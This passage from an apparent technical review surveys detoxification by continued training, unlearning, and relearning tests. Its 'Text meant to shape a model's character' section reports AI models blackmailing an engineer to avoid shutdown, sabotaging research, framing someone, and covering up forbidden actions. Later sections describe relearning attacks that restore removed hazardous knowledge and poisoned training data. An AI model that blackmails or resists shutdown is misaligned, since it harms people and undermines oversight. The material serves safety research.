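|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 31.5% | 46.7% | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Random components | 28.4% | 44.1% | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Components in the circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that maps help with knowledge, which depends mainly on the slow-moving feed-forward parts, but not with skills, which depend on attention. The figures support this only weakly. The circuit beat the random choice by two points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention for biology, and by 0.3 and 0.8 for induction. All the biology scores are also close to the 25% that guessing would give, so there was little room for one method to beat another.

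They retrained components instead of cutting them, and each component was an entire weight matrix containing the weights of thousands of neurons. A good map of single neurons could therefore still be more useful than their results suggest. The circuit did beat a random choice of components on arithmetic once they made it larger. A circuit taken from the model after fine-tuning worked better than one taken before, but finding it requires fine-tuning the model first.

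For cut-and-repair, the more important result is probably that circuits move during training, because the repair step is itself further training. The attention neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots cut from GPT-2 Large to reduce its toxicity belong to the part of the network that moved most in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Even after a cut that removes the right neurons, the model can still rebuild the same behaviour elsewhere during repair, so the outcome depends heavily on the content of the repair data.

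## Experiments with continued training on curated text

Several groups have tried retraining without first cutting any parameters. They trained a model further on clean text and measured how much harmful content was left. This method doesn't require knowing which neurons are linked to harmful content. The early experiments deal with offensive text, and newer ones with how a model acts when it has a chance to do something unethical. None of the groups tried to remove hazardous knowledge.

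### Why content fades unevenly

Continued training raises the probability of whatever the new text contains. Probabilities add up to 1, so other tokens have to lose some. Let $z_v$ be the raw score that the model gives token $v$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. At each position, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial z_v} = p_\theta(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \mathbb{1}[v = x_t]$$

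where the last term is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Training therefore pushes down the score of every absent token in proportion to its current probability. An insult with a probability of 0.05 gets a push fifty times as strong as one with a probability of 0.001.

Curated text, however, consists mostly of passages where the model already assigns insults a low probability, so training on it lowers that probability only slightly. The curators left out the passages where an insult would be likely, such as the middle of a quarrel. Training on clean text can still change what the model writes in those contexts, because the same parameters are used for all text, but the effect is indirect. Toxicity should therefore fall less after toxic openings than after harmless ones.

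A neural network that learns one task and then another often loses much of the first. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, called *catastrophic forgetting*, in 1989. It is usually unwanted, and developers limit it by mixing old data into the new. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes training on non-toxic text as a deliberate use of this forgetting. The model stops training on toxic text and is supposed to forget it, but it also stops training on everything else that the curated text leaves out.

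Deleting a neuron removes its contribution on every input, whereas continued training makes small changes to many parameters and stops when the output looks good enough. Whatever produced the old content may remain, outweighed by something newer, and further training, even on harmless text, may revive it. Hazardous knowledge should be especially hard to suppress this way, because text that never mentions a virus provides very little training signal to change what the model predicts after a question about that virus.

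### The first experiments, on GPT-2

The early studies are now mostly of historical interest because they used raw pre-trained models, while today's chatbots go through much more training before release. They still provide the clearest measurements of the effect of clean text by itself.

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to sort OpenWebText documents by toxicity, then trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of them, which a later paper describes as the least toxic 2% of the corpus. For comparison, they trained another copy on toxic documents. For a third copy, they began each training document with a label marking it as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic label before every test prompt. They measured toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

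| Further training | No prompt | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Labelled documents | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Continued training on clean text was one of the most effective methods that Gehman and colleagues tried, but the model still produced at least one toxic continuation for more than half of the toxic openings. The score fell by about a third for toxic openings, from 0.88 to 0.59, and by about half for harmless ones, from 0.48 to 0.23. Part of the difference between these two drops comes from how the score is calculated. If all openings of each kind were alike and every try independent, the share of single continuations that were toxic would have fallen by more than half in both cases, from 8.1% to 3.5% for toxic openings and from 2.6% to 1.0% for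 harmless ones.

Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the score on toxic openings only to 0.81, so most of the toxicity didn't depend on those words. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it writes, reached 0.49, but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per opening for PPLM, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others.

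A short phase of training greatly changed the model's tendency to produce toxic text, lowering it when the documents were curated and raising it in the copy trained on toxic documents. Someone could presumably undo the cleaning with just as little training.

### Larger models change less

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, repeated the experiment on five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pre-trained on the same corpus. They also tried replacing the web documents with text that each model wrote itself. The model first wrote freely. The researchers cut its least toxic documents in half, used the first halves as prompts for more text, and kept the cleaner 50% of the results according to Perspective API. They then trained the model on that text for three passes. These are the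 toxicity probabilities on toxic openings:

| Parameters | Before | After clean web text | After self-written text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after self-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 88% | 72% | 69% | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 90% | 79% | 77% | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 8.3 billion | 89% | 79% | 76% | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 530 billion | 88% | 82% | 80% | 6.3 | 7.9 |

All the models started out about equally toxic, and the largest changed least. Its score on harmless openings fell from 51% to 32%. By the same rough conversion, this cuts the rate per try by nearly half, compared with about a quarter on toxic openings, so the difference between the two kinds of opening is not just an artefact of the measure here.

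The largest model also lost the most language ability. Its perplexity rose to that of an 8.3-billion-parameter model without the extra training. It still did better than that smaller model on nine language tasks, averaging 62.6% against 60.0%, though this was down from 64.6% before the training. Doubling the self-written text lowered toxicity on toxic openings to 78%. Training for five passes instead of three lowered it to 76%, but average accuracy on the tasks fell to 58.8%, below the smaller model's.

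Wang and colleagues' smallest model is about the same size as Gehman and colleagues' GPT-2 and started from the same 88%, but training on clean web text lowered its figure only to 72%, compared with 59% for GPT-2. The two models were pretrained on different corpora, and Perspective API changes over time, so comparisons between papers are unreliable. The scores seem sound within Wang and colleagues' study, where 187 crowdworkers rated 5,700 continuations from 19 models, and the models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with Perspective API's scores.

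Wang and colleagues reduced the damage to the largest model by freezing its parameters and training small additional layers, called adapters. Perplexity then rose only to 7.2, and toxicity was about the same. But anyone who has the files can remove the adapters and recover the original model.

DExperts, which steers each token with one model trained on clean text and one trained on toxic text, reduced the 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity to 47% on toxic openings. It also lowered the model's average accuracy from 54.3% to 46.2%, slightly worse than an untouched model a tenth of the size. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) reasonably concludes that such methods clean the output best, while continued training does less harm to the model's general predictions.

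### Using toxic text to clean a model

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, combined the two approaches on GPT-2. They trained one copy on non-toxic documents and another on toxic ones, then compared the two copies' predictions for each next token:

$$\Delta(w) = p_{\text{clean}}(w) - p_{\text{toxic}}(w)$$

When $\Delta(w)$ is negative, the toxic copy assigns the token $w$ a higher probability than the clean copy does, and the program multiplies the clean copy's probability for $w$ by $e^{100\,\Delta(w)}$. A token keeps about 37% of its clean-copy probability if the toxic copy's probability is one percentage point higher, and less than 1% if it is five points higher.

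Their test used 1,225 openings that had drawn toxic text from every standard model Gehman and colleagues examined. GPT-2 without further training wrote toxic continuations for 38.9% of them. Training on the least toxic 2% of the documents lowered this to 16.5%, and training on the least toxic 5% lowered it to 11.2%. Adding the penalty from a toxic copy lowered it to 5.75%, or about 70 openings. Gehman and colleagues' 0.59 is a score over 25 tries, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

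The 5% set worked better even though its average toxicity score was higher, at 2.4% compared with 1.4% for the 2% set. It was two and a half times as large, but the model was also trained for more steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of varied text from that of longer training.

The penalty requires a second model to run alongside the first. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, found a way to put the contrast between a normal and a toxic model into ordinary text. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL, a version with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then generated text that the original model finds likely and the toxic copy finds unlikely, choosing tokens by the score

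$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

and excluding tokens that the original model itself considered too improbable, since the text would otherwise become incoherent. Finally, they trained other models on the result.

The method is a relative of task arithmetic, which subtracts a toxic direction from the parameters. Let $\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$ be that direction. For small changes, $\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{base}}(x) + \tau^{\top}\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$, which gives

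$$s(x) \approx -\tau^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

A training step on $x$ moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$, so text with a high score moves them away from $\tau$. The same text can be used to train models with different architectures, whereas task arithmetic requires a toxic copy of each model because one can't subtract the parameters of one architecture from another.

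Lu and colleagues tested three larger models on ToxiGen and scored the output with an open classifier called Detoxify. The scores again cover 25 tries, but they can't be compared with Gehman and colleagues' scores because the prompts and classifier were different.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Variety before | Variety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
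| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 34.4% | 30.2% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.33 | 39.3% | 34.0% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.29 | 41.7% | 36.3% | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Variety here is the number of different word pairs in the continuations, relative to their length. The text clearly transfers between models, and toxicity also fell for prompts about disability, which the hate-speech examples hadn't covered. But the MMLU losses are larger than they look, because guessing gives 25% and each model lost between a third and nearly half of its margin above that. The loss of variety also makes the toxicity figures harder to interpret, because 25 similar continuations offer fewer chances for one to be toxic.

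These results come from the higher of two learning rates. At the lower one, the output of Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B stayed almost as varied as before, though Falcon-7B's still lost almost a quarter of its variety. Llama-2-7B's toxicity fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. OPT-6.7B did better, falling to 0.55 with almost no loss on MMLU. The method reduced toxicity in every case, but the size of the reduction at a given setting varied a great deal between models, although Lu and colleagues present the method as needing no adjustment for each one.

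### Text by and about minorities

Xu and colleagues further trained GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters, on the non-toxic part of Civil Comments. They also tried three methods applied during text generation. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. All the methods that change the model's predictions made it worse at predicting tweets in white-aligned English, and much worse at predicting tweets in African American English or with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, one of the generation-time methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority. Some of the general rise came from training on news comments and testing on tweets, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference between groups.

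Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the cleaned models with those from the original. Continued training did the least damage, and was the only method whose output they didn't rate as less fluent than GPT-2's. But continuations from every cleaned model tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so the names of those groups are overrepresented in comments labelled toxic. Training a model only on comments labelled non-toxic therefore gives it less exposure to the dialect and the group names as well as to the abuse. Longer training makes the problem worse.

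Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4 after deleting documents above a chosen Perspective API score. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. It raised the loss on every group's text, but more for articles about actresses than actors, more for articles about Hispanic Americans than European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than white-aligned tweets. The unfiltered model had predicted the articles about actors and actresses equally well, so the filter introduced that gap.

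Filtering also made the automatic toxicity scores less reliable. Human raters found that most of the very high scores for the strongly cleaned models' continuations were false positives. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that were classified as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might mainly teach a model to avoid such words. When Welbl and colleagues prompted this model with tweets, the classifier rated its continuations of African American English as more toxic than those of white-aligned English, but human raters saw no clear difference.

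Wang and colleagues tested their own 1.3-billion-parameter model for this problem and got a milder result. After the model was trained on text it had generated, its perplexity rose by about 9% on Wikipedia sentences about actors and on those about actresses. For ethnic groups, the rise ranged from about 9% for European Americans to 10% for Hispanic Americans. Self-generated text may be safer than news comments because it resembles what the model already produces. But the test used encyclopedia sentences about these groups, so it can't show whether the model became worse at a dialect.

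Small differences in loss are also weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share $\varepsilon$ of what the model writes, it raises the loss per token by at most $-\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the length of the document. A filter that rejects 99% of 100-token texts would add no more than 0.046, even if it rejected every text that mentions women. They warn that similar effects of other methods, including fine-tuning, may not show up in the loss.

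Perspective API may have improved since these studies. Park and Rudzicz cite its developers' tests, which used the same sentences for every group and changed only the group mentioned. The classifier separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly for each group. This is reassuring about group names but provides little evidence about dialect. Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues think that better labels or less biased classifiers could reduce the harm, and Welbl and colleagues don't regard the trade-off as inevitable. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing* tries to reduce toxicity and social bias together during generation, but doesn't change the trained model.

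### Text meant to shape a model's character

More recent work at Anthropic uses curated text to give models examples of good behavior as well as to displace bad behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with the company's Claude 4 models, which, in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. Like producing offensive text, this is a tendency, so good examples might shift it.

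Researchers first generated dilemmas much like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. In other versions, the AI also explained its ethical reasons. They then tried quite different data, conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice.

| Training text | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour on three tests |
|---|---|---|
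| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text resembling the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where training on test-like dilemmas had not helped. The advice's quality depended on a final step in which a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than without training.

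Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents written to look like ordinary pre-training text, which is closer to what the detoxification studies did. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI systems behaving admirably, none of which involved blackmail. Training on a large set of both kinds lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers, and that training added to it. This matters to developers because later training might have undone the improvement. Still, a model that commits blackmail in about one scenario in five isn't safe, and the researchers see these documents as one ingredient among several.

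Their explanation resembles the account of uneven fading. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about rogue AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after the constitution training, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

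Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems over the internet and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some texts generalise much better than others, but they measured this with fictional dilemmas and a limited audit. They say they can't rule out situations where a model would do something harmful on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of narrow change. Training on test-like dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained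 with the newer methods.

### What makes text trustworthy

Several of these experiments show that it isn't enough to train on whatever text passes a safety filter. Wang and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, and its toxicity probability rose slightly, from 59% to 61%. They suspect that the comments, though individually acceptable, were on average more toxic than the text the model generated itself. Training on Anthropic's first 10,000 transcripts also had little effect, although all of them had passed a check for good behaviour.

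A very low toxicity score is no better as a guide. Plain samples from GPT-2 XL averaged 0.008 on Detoxify, and Lu and colleagues' specially generated text averaged 0.003. Both scores are close to zero, but training on the generated text reduced toxicity more. A classifier for political leaning also rated 45% of the generated text as left-leaning and 30% as right-leaning, compared with 51% and 23% of the plain samples. A developer who checked only for toxicity would not have noticed this political shift in the training text.

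Wang and colleagues warn that text written by the model itself may also inherit the model's social biases, and that the classifier they use to clean this text may then delete mentions of minorities.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to screen for. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported that training text can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Developers also cannot count on diluting bad text with good, because Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, November 2026).

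Developers therefore have to judge curated text partly by how it affects a model's results on tests that don't resemble the text. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like dilemmas risky because it lowers the score on the test without making the model much better elsewhere, and the developer can then no longer use that test to detect the problem.

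## Relearning tests of whether the content is gone

A model can pass every test of its output while its parameters still hold the harmful content. To check for this, experimenters train both the edited model and an oracle model on the removed content and compare how much text each needs to learn it.

Let $N(s)$ be the number of training tokens a model needs to reach a score $s$ on a test of the removed content. The comparison is then

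$$R(s)=\frac{N_{\text{oracle}}(s)}{N_{\text{edited}}(s)}$$

If the oracle needs 10 million tokens and the edited model needs 100,000, $R$ is 100 and the content was mostly still there. If $R$ is close to 1, the edited model had no advantage over the oracle. Starting scores also matter, because a gain in accuracy is hard to interpret when one model started lower than another. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at nearly identical accuracy after unlearning.

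Retraining after cutting parameters could bring the harmful content back, because it differs from a relearning test only in the choice of text. A developer can filter the retraining data so that it doesn't teach the content again. But even harmless text might restore content from traces that the cut left behind, and no filter would prevent that.

### A pruned model that recovered

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model that reads a whole sentence at once, to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and other words, set the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task. They did the same with DistilGPT2, which predicts the next token.

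The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons cut | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons cut | DistilGPT2, random neurons cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After the cut | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

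DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained it within two epochs. The concept also moved to earlier layers. Before the cut, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share had fallen to 9%, and the share two layers earlier had risen from 14% to 20%. Neurons that came to represent the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began responding to "Maltese" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch it responded to both "Maltese" and "Bronze".

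However, the retraining data contained the concept, with 7,140 labelled place names in the English training set, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after retraining on clean data. The recovery also wasn't clearly faster than learning the task afresh, since the model had originally learned it from three epochs of the same data.

In DistilGPT2, random cuts did more damage than cuts to the neurons ranked as important, so the ranking can't have found the neurons that model most depended on. Lo and colleagues interpret the slower recovery after random cuts as a sign that fast recovery is specific to pruned concepts, but the randomly cut model also had more damage to recover from.

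The experiment shows that a network can lose half its neurons and quickly rebuild a function in the other half. So even a cut that does a lot of damage at first may not last.

### Retraining on some facts and testing for others

To show that content survived unlearning, an experimenter has to retrain the model on text that couldn't have taught it that content. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this with independent facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They made Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, unlearn all the facts in a set, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so a held-out fact that returns must have remained in the parameters.

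Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the parameters after a perfect removal would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy on the held-out facts:

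$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact. The facts included a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that share information. The forgotten years still came back when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, which suggests that RMU didn't fail merely because it also had to preserve other abilities.

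Some of the recovered accuracy could come from practice at taking tests, because the retraining used multiple-choice questions. The recovery rate partly corrects for this, since the original model gets the same practice. Deeb and Roger also invented random birthdays for random names and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so practice added a few points at most. The recovery rate still overstates the attack's success, because a model that only guesses has a rate above zero. If the original model scores 75%, that rate is 33%.

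Deeb and Roger also tried to remove these birthdays from a model that had learned them by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from pre-training. Because models learn harmful web content during pre-training, this is a reason to distrust results from TOFU, a popular benchmark in which models first learn facts about 200 invented authors by fine-tuning.

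Deeb and Roger checked the test on a model they had built to contain hidden knowledge. They trained birthdays into the first half of the layers, then trained only the second half to conceal some of them. This lowered accuracy on the concealed birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of those quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test can still miss hidden knowledge if a method conceals each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest. Failing to recover a fact is therefore weaker evidence that it is gone than recovering it is that it remained. The test also requires independent facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into them.

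### Bringing content back with harmless text

Deeb and Roger still retrained on facts from the material the model was supposed to forget, whereas repair data would contain none of it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) came closer to repair in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background that didn't answer any test question. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs, which they call *benign relearning*, and asked 70 questions without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

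| Unlearning method, applied to Zephyr-7B | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.92 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent with training on a retain set | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 1.0 | 5.08 |

Negative preference optimisation is a gentler method related to gradient ascent that trains the model to avoid the answers in the forget set. The scores after relearning are close to the original, but they measure how relevant and useful an answer looks, so a fluent wrong answer could also have scored well. In the example Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model's answer was barely readable, so some of the improvement may come from the model writing proper sentences again.

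With RMU, the conclusion depended even more on the choice of test. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy, but they couldn't get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten content.

Training on general text can also restore an unlearned model's scores. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, fine-tuned three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B for 200 steps on Wikipedia articles. The three had scored about 30% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64.3% for the original model. The fine-tuning restored the original score in the models treated with RMU and with ELM, another earlier method. It used 1,600 passages, about a hundredth as many as O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks on filtered models. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) had already found that 100 steps on OpenWebText were usually enough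 to restore biology scores completely.

Most of what returned in these recoveries was probably knowledge the model still stored after unlearning. Practice with the test format can't explain them, because Wikipedia articles aren't multiple-choice questions. The model might have regained general test-taking habits once training repaired the damage from unlearning, but always choosing the longest answer gives only 46% on these questions, well short of 64.3%. The articles probably didn't teach much of the biology either, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained nothing from Wikipedia text.

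RMU's designers had also used Wikipedia as their retain set. A developer choosing harmless text to repair a damaged model would probably choose something similar, and in these experiments, training on Wikipedia undid the unlearning.

McKinney and colleagues' own method, K-FADE, did better on this test. It raises the loss on the forget set while using an estimate of how each change to the parameters would affect the output on the retain set:

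$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,G^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how badly the model predicts the forget set, $\eta$ is the step size, and the matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the retain-set output is to each combination of parameters. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ makes the step small in sensitive directions. Of the three methods, K-FADE held up best against fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but fine-tuning on harmless biology papers restored most of the score. McKinney and colleagues say the method can't protect a model whose weights are public.

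They also tried to repeat the unlearning cheaply after fine-tuning, by adding the original change in the parameters to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

This lowered the biology score again, even after fine-tuning on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's change than with the other methods' changes. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could do this after every round of training. The equivalent for a pruned model would be to zero the same neurons again after repair, which would work only if the content had returned to those neurons. In Lo and colleagues' experiment, the concept instead moved to earlier layers, and the pruned neurons stayed at zero or took on other functions.

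### Why harmless text works

Hu and colleagues reproduced benign relearning on a small scale. They trained a model to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often stood next to each other, then made it unlearn them. When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model also produced "Mark" again, although the retraining text didn't contain that name. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair every time if the pair had originally appeared seven times per list, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared only once.

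The proposed explanation is that unlearning makes each token less likely but leaves the association between tokens intact, so restoring one token helps restore its partner. If this also holds for real facts, models should relearn common knowledge more easily than rare knowledge. That would help with removing obscure hazardous knowledge, but the evidence comes from a list of first names, which is very different from a subject like virology.

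Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause inside the model. They estimated each neuron's influence on a correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability:

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

A neuron with a positive value pushes the model towards the answer $y$, and one with a negative value pushes it away. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, the positive influences should have shrunk. In most methods tested, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. The neurons that held the knowledge were still working, but others now counteracted them, and further training could disturb that balance.

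Yang and colleagues then retrained the unlearned models on a small part of the forget set, and separately on 1,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Retraining on some of the forgotten facts restored up to about three-quarters of the rest. The results for ordinary instructions are harder to interpret because most recoveries were below 33%, which is about what guessing gives on this benchmark. The clearest exception was a Qwen model treated with gradient ascent, which recovered to 64%.

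This account applies less directly to pruning, because setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution without training other neurons to oppose it. Hu, Yang, McKinney and their colleagues all tested models fine-tuned to withhold content, so their results suggest, but don't show, what clean repair data might do to a pruned model.

### Sentence form and subject

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that repair data may not be safe even if it avoids the removed subject. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to restore the authors' names with two kinds of retraining data. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for different authors' names, in the same form as the forgotten questions.

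After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the forgotten authors restored none of their names, even though the retraining text contained them. Retraining on similarly worded questions about other authors restored the forgotten names within a few updates.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute this to uneven forgetting. The answers that give the authors' names share a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent suppressed this phrase more than the names after it. Retraining on any text with the same phrasing restored the phrase, and the model gave the names again. When the researchers reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

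Yoon, Hong and colleagues also challenge a finding from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that training on text about a related subject restores the most removed content. BLUR's related and unrelated datasets differed in size, so the models trained on them received different numbers of updates. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the difference disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the characters.

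Their main results still come from short, fixed phrases that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Hazardous passages in web text have no single template, so sentence form may matter less there. But the finding makes subject filters look less reliable for choosing repair data. A set of harmless questions and answers could have the same form as harmful ones, and a filter that checks only the subject would let it through.

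### Relearning a tendency

These experiments concern facts, but producing offensive text is mainly a tendency. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied how training changes tendencies, including refusal of harmful requests and the sentiment of a model's writing. They trained models towards a behaviour, weakened it with other training, and then trained towards it again. The models relearned the behaviour faster than they had first learned it, even when little of it remained in their output before the retraining.

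They derive a formula for the change in a behaviour at each step. In simplified form, with $p$ as the probability that a reply will show the behaviour,

$$\Delta p\;\propto\;p\,(1-p)\,\big(F_{\text{rebound}}+F_{\text{drive}}\big)$$

The driving force comes from the new training data, and the rebound force opposes the model's current behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of replies that show a behaviour, is 0.25 when that share is half and about 0.001 when it is one in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped writing insults might therefore change slowly at first during retraining and then quickly, so a short relearning test could give a falsely reassuring result. The derivation assumes that the way training examples affect one another stays roughly stable, which may not hold over long training.

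The comparison with an oracle is also less useful for offensive text. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, so the oracle would learn to do it quickly too. A ratio near 1 would then show that the tendency was gone, but it could still return. In practice, developers need to know whether ordinary later training would bring it back by accident.

### Same outputs, different parameters

One might hope that unlearning fails these tests only because current methods imitate the oracle badly. Lee and colleagues tested this by making the imitation almost perfect. They took the model that knew both English and Korean and trained it to copy the oracle that knew only English, on text in both languages. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

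$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{v} p_{\text{oracle}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(v)}{p_{\text{copy}}(v)}$$

The sum covers every possible next token $v$ and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it fell almost to zero. A repeat of the experiment with arithmetic used an oracle that had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

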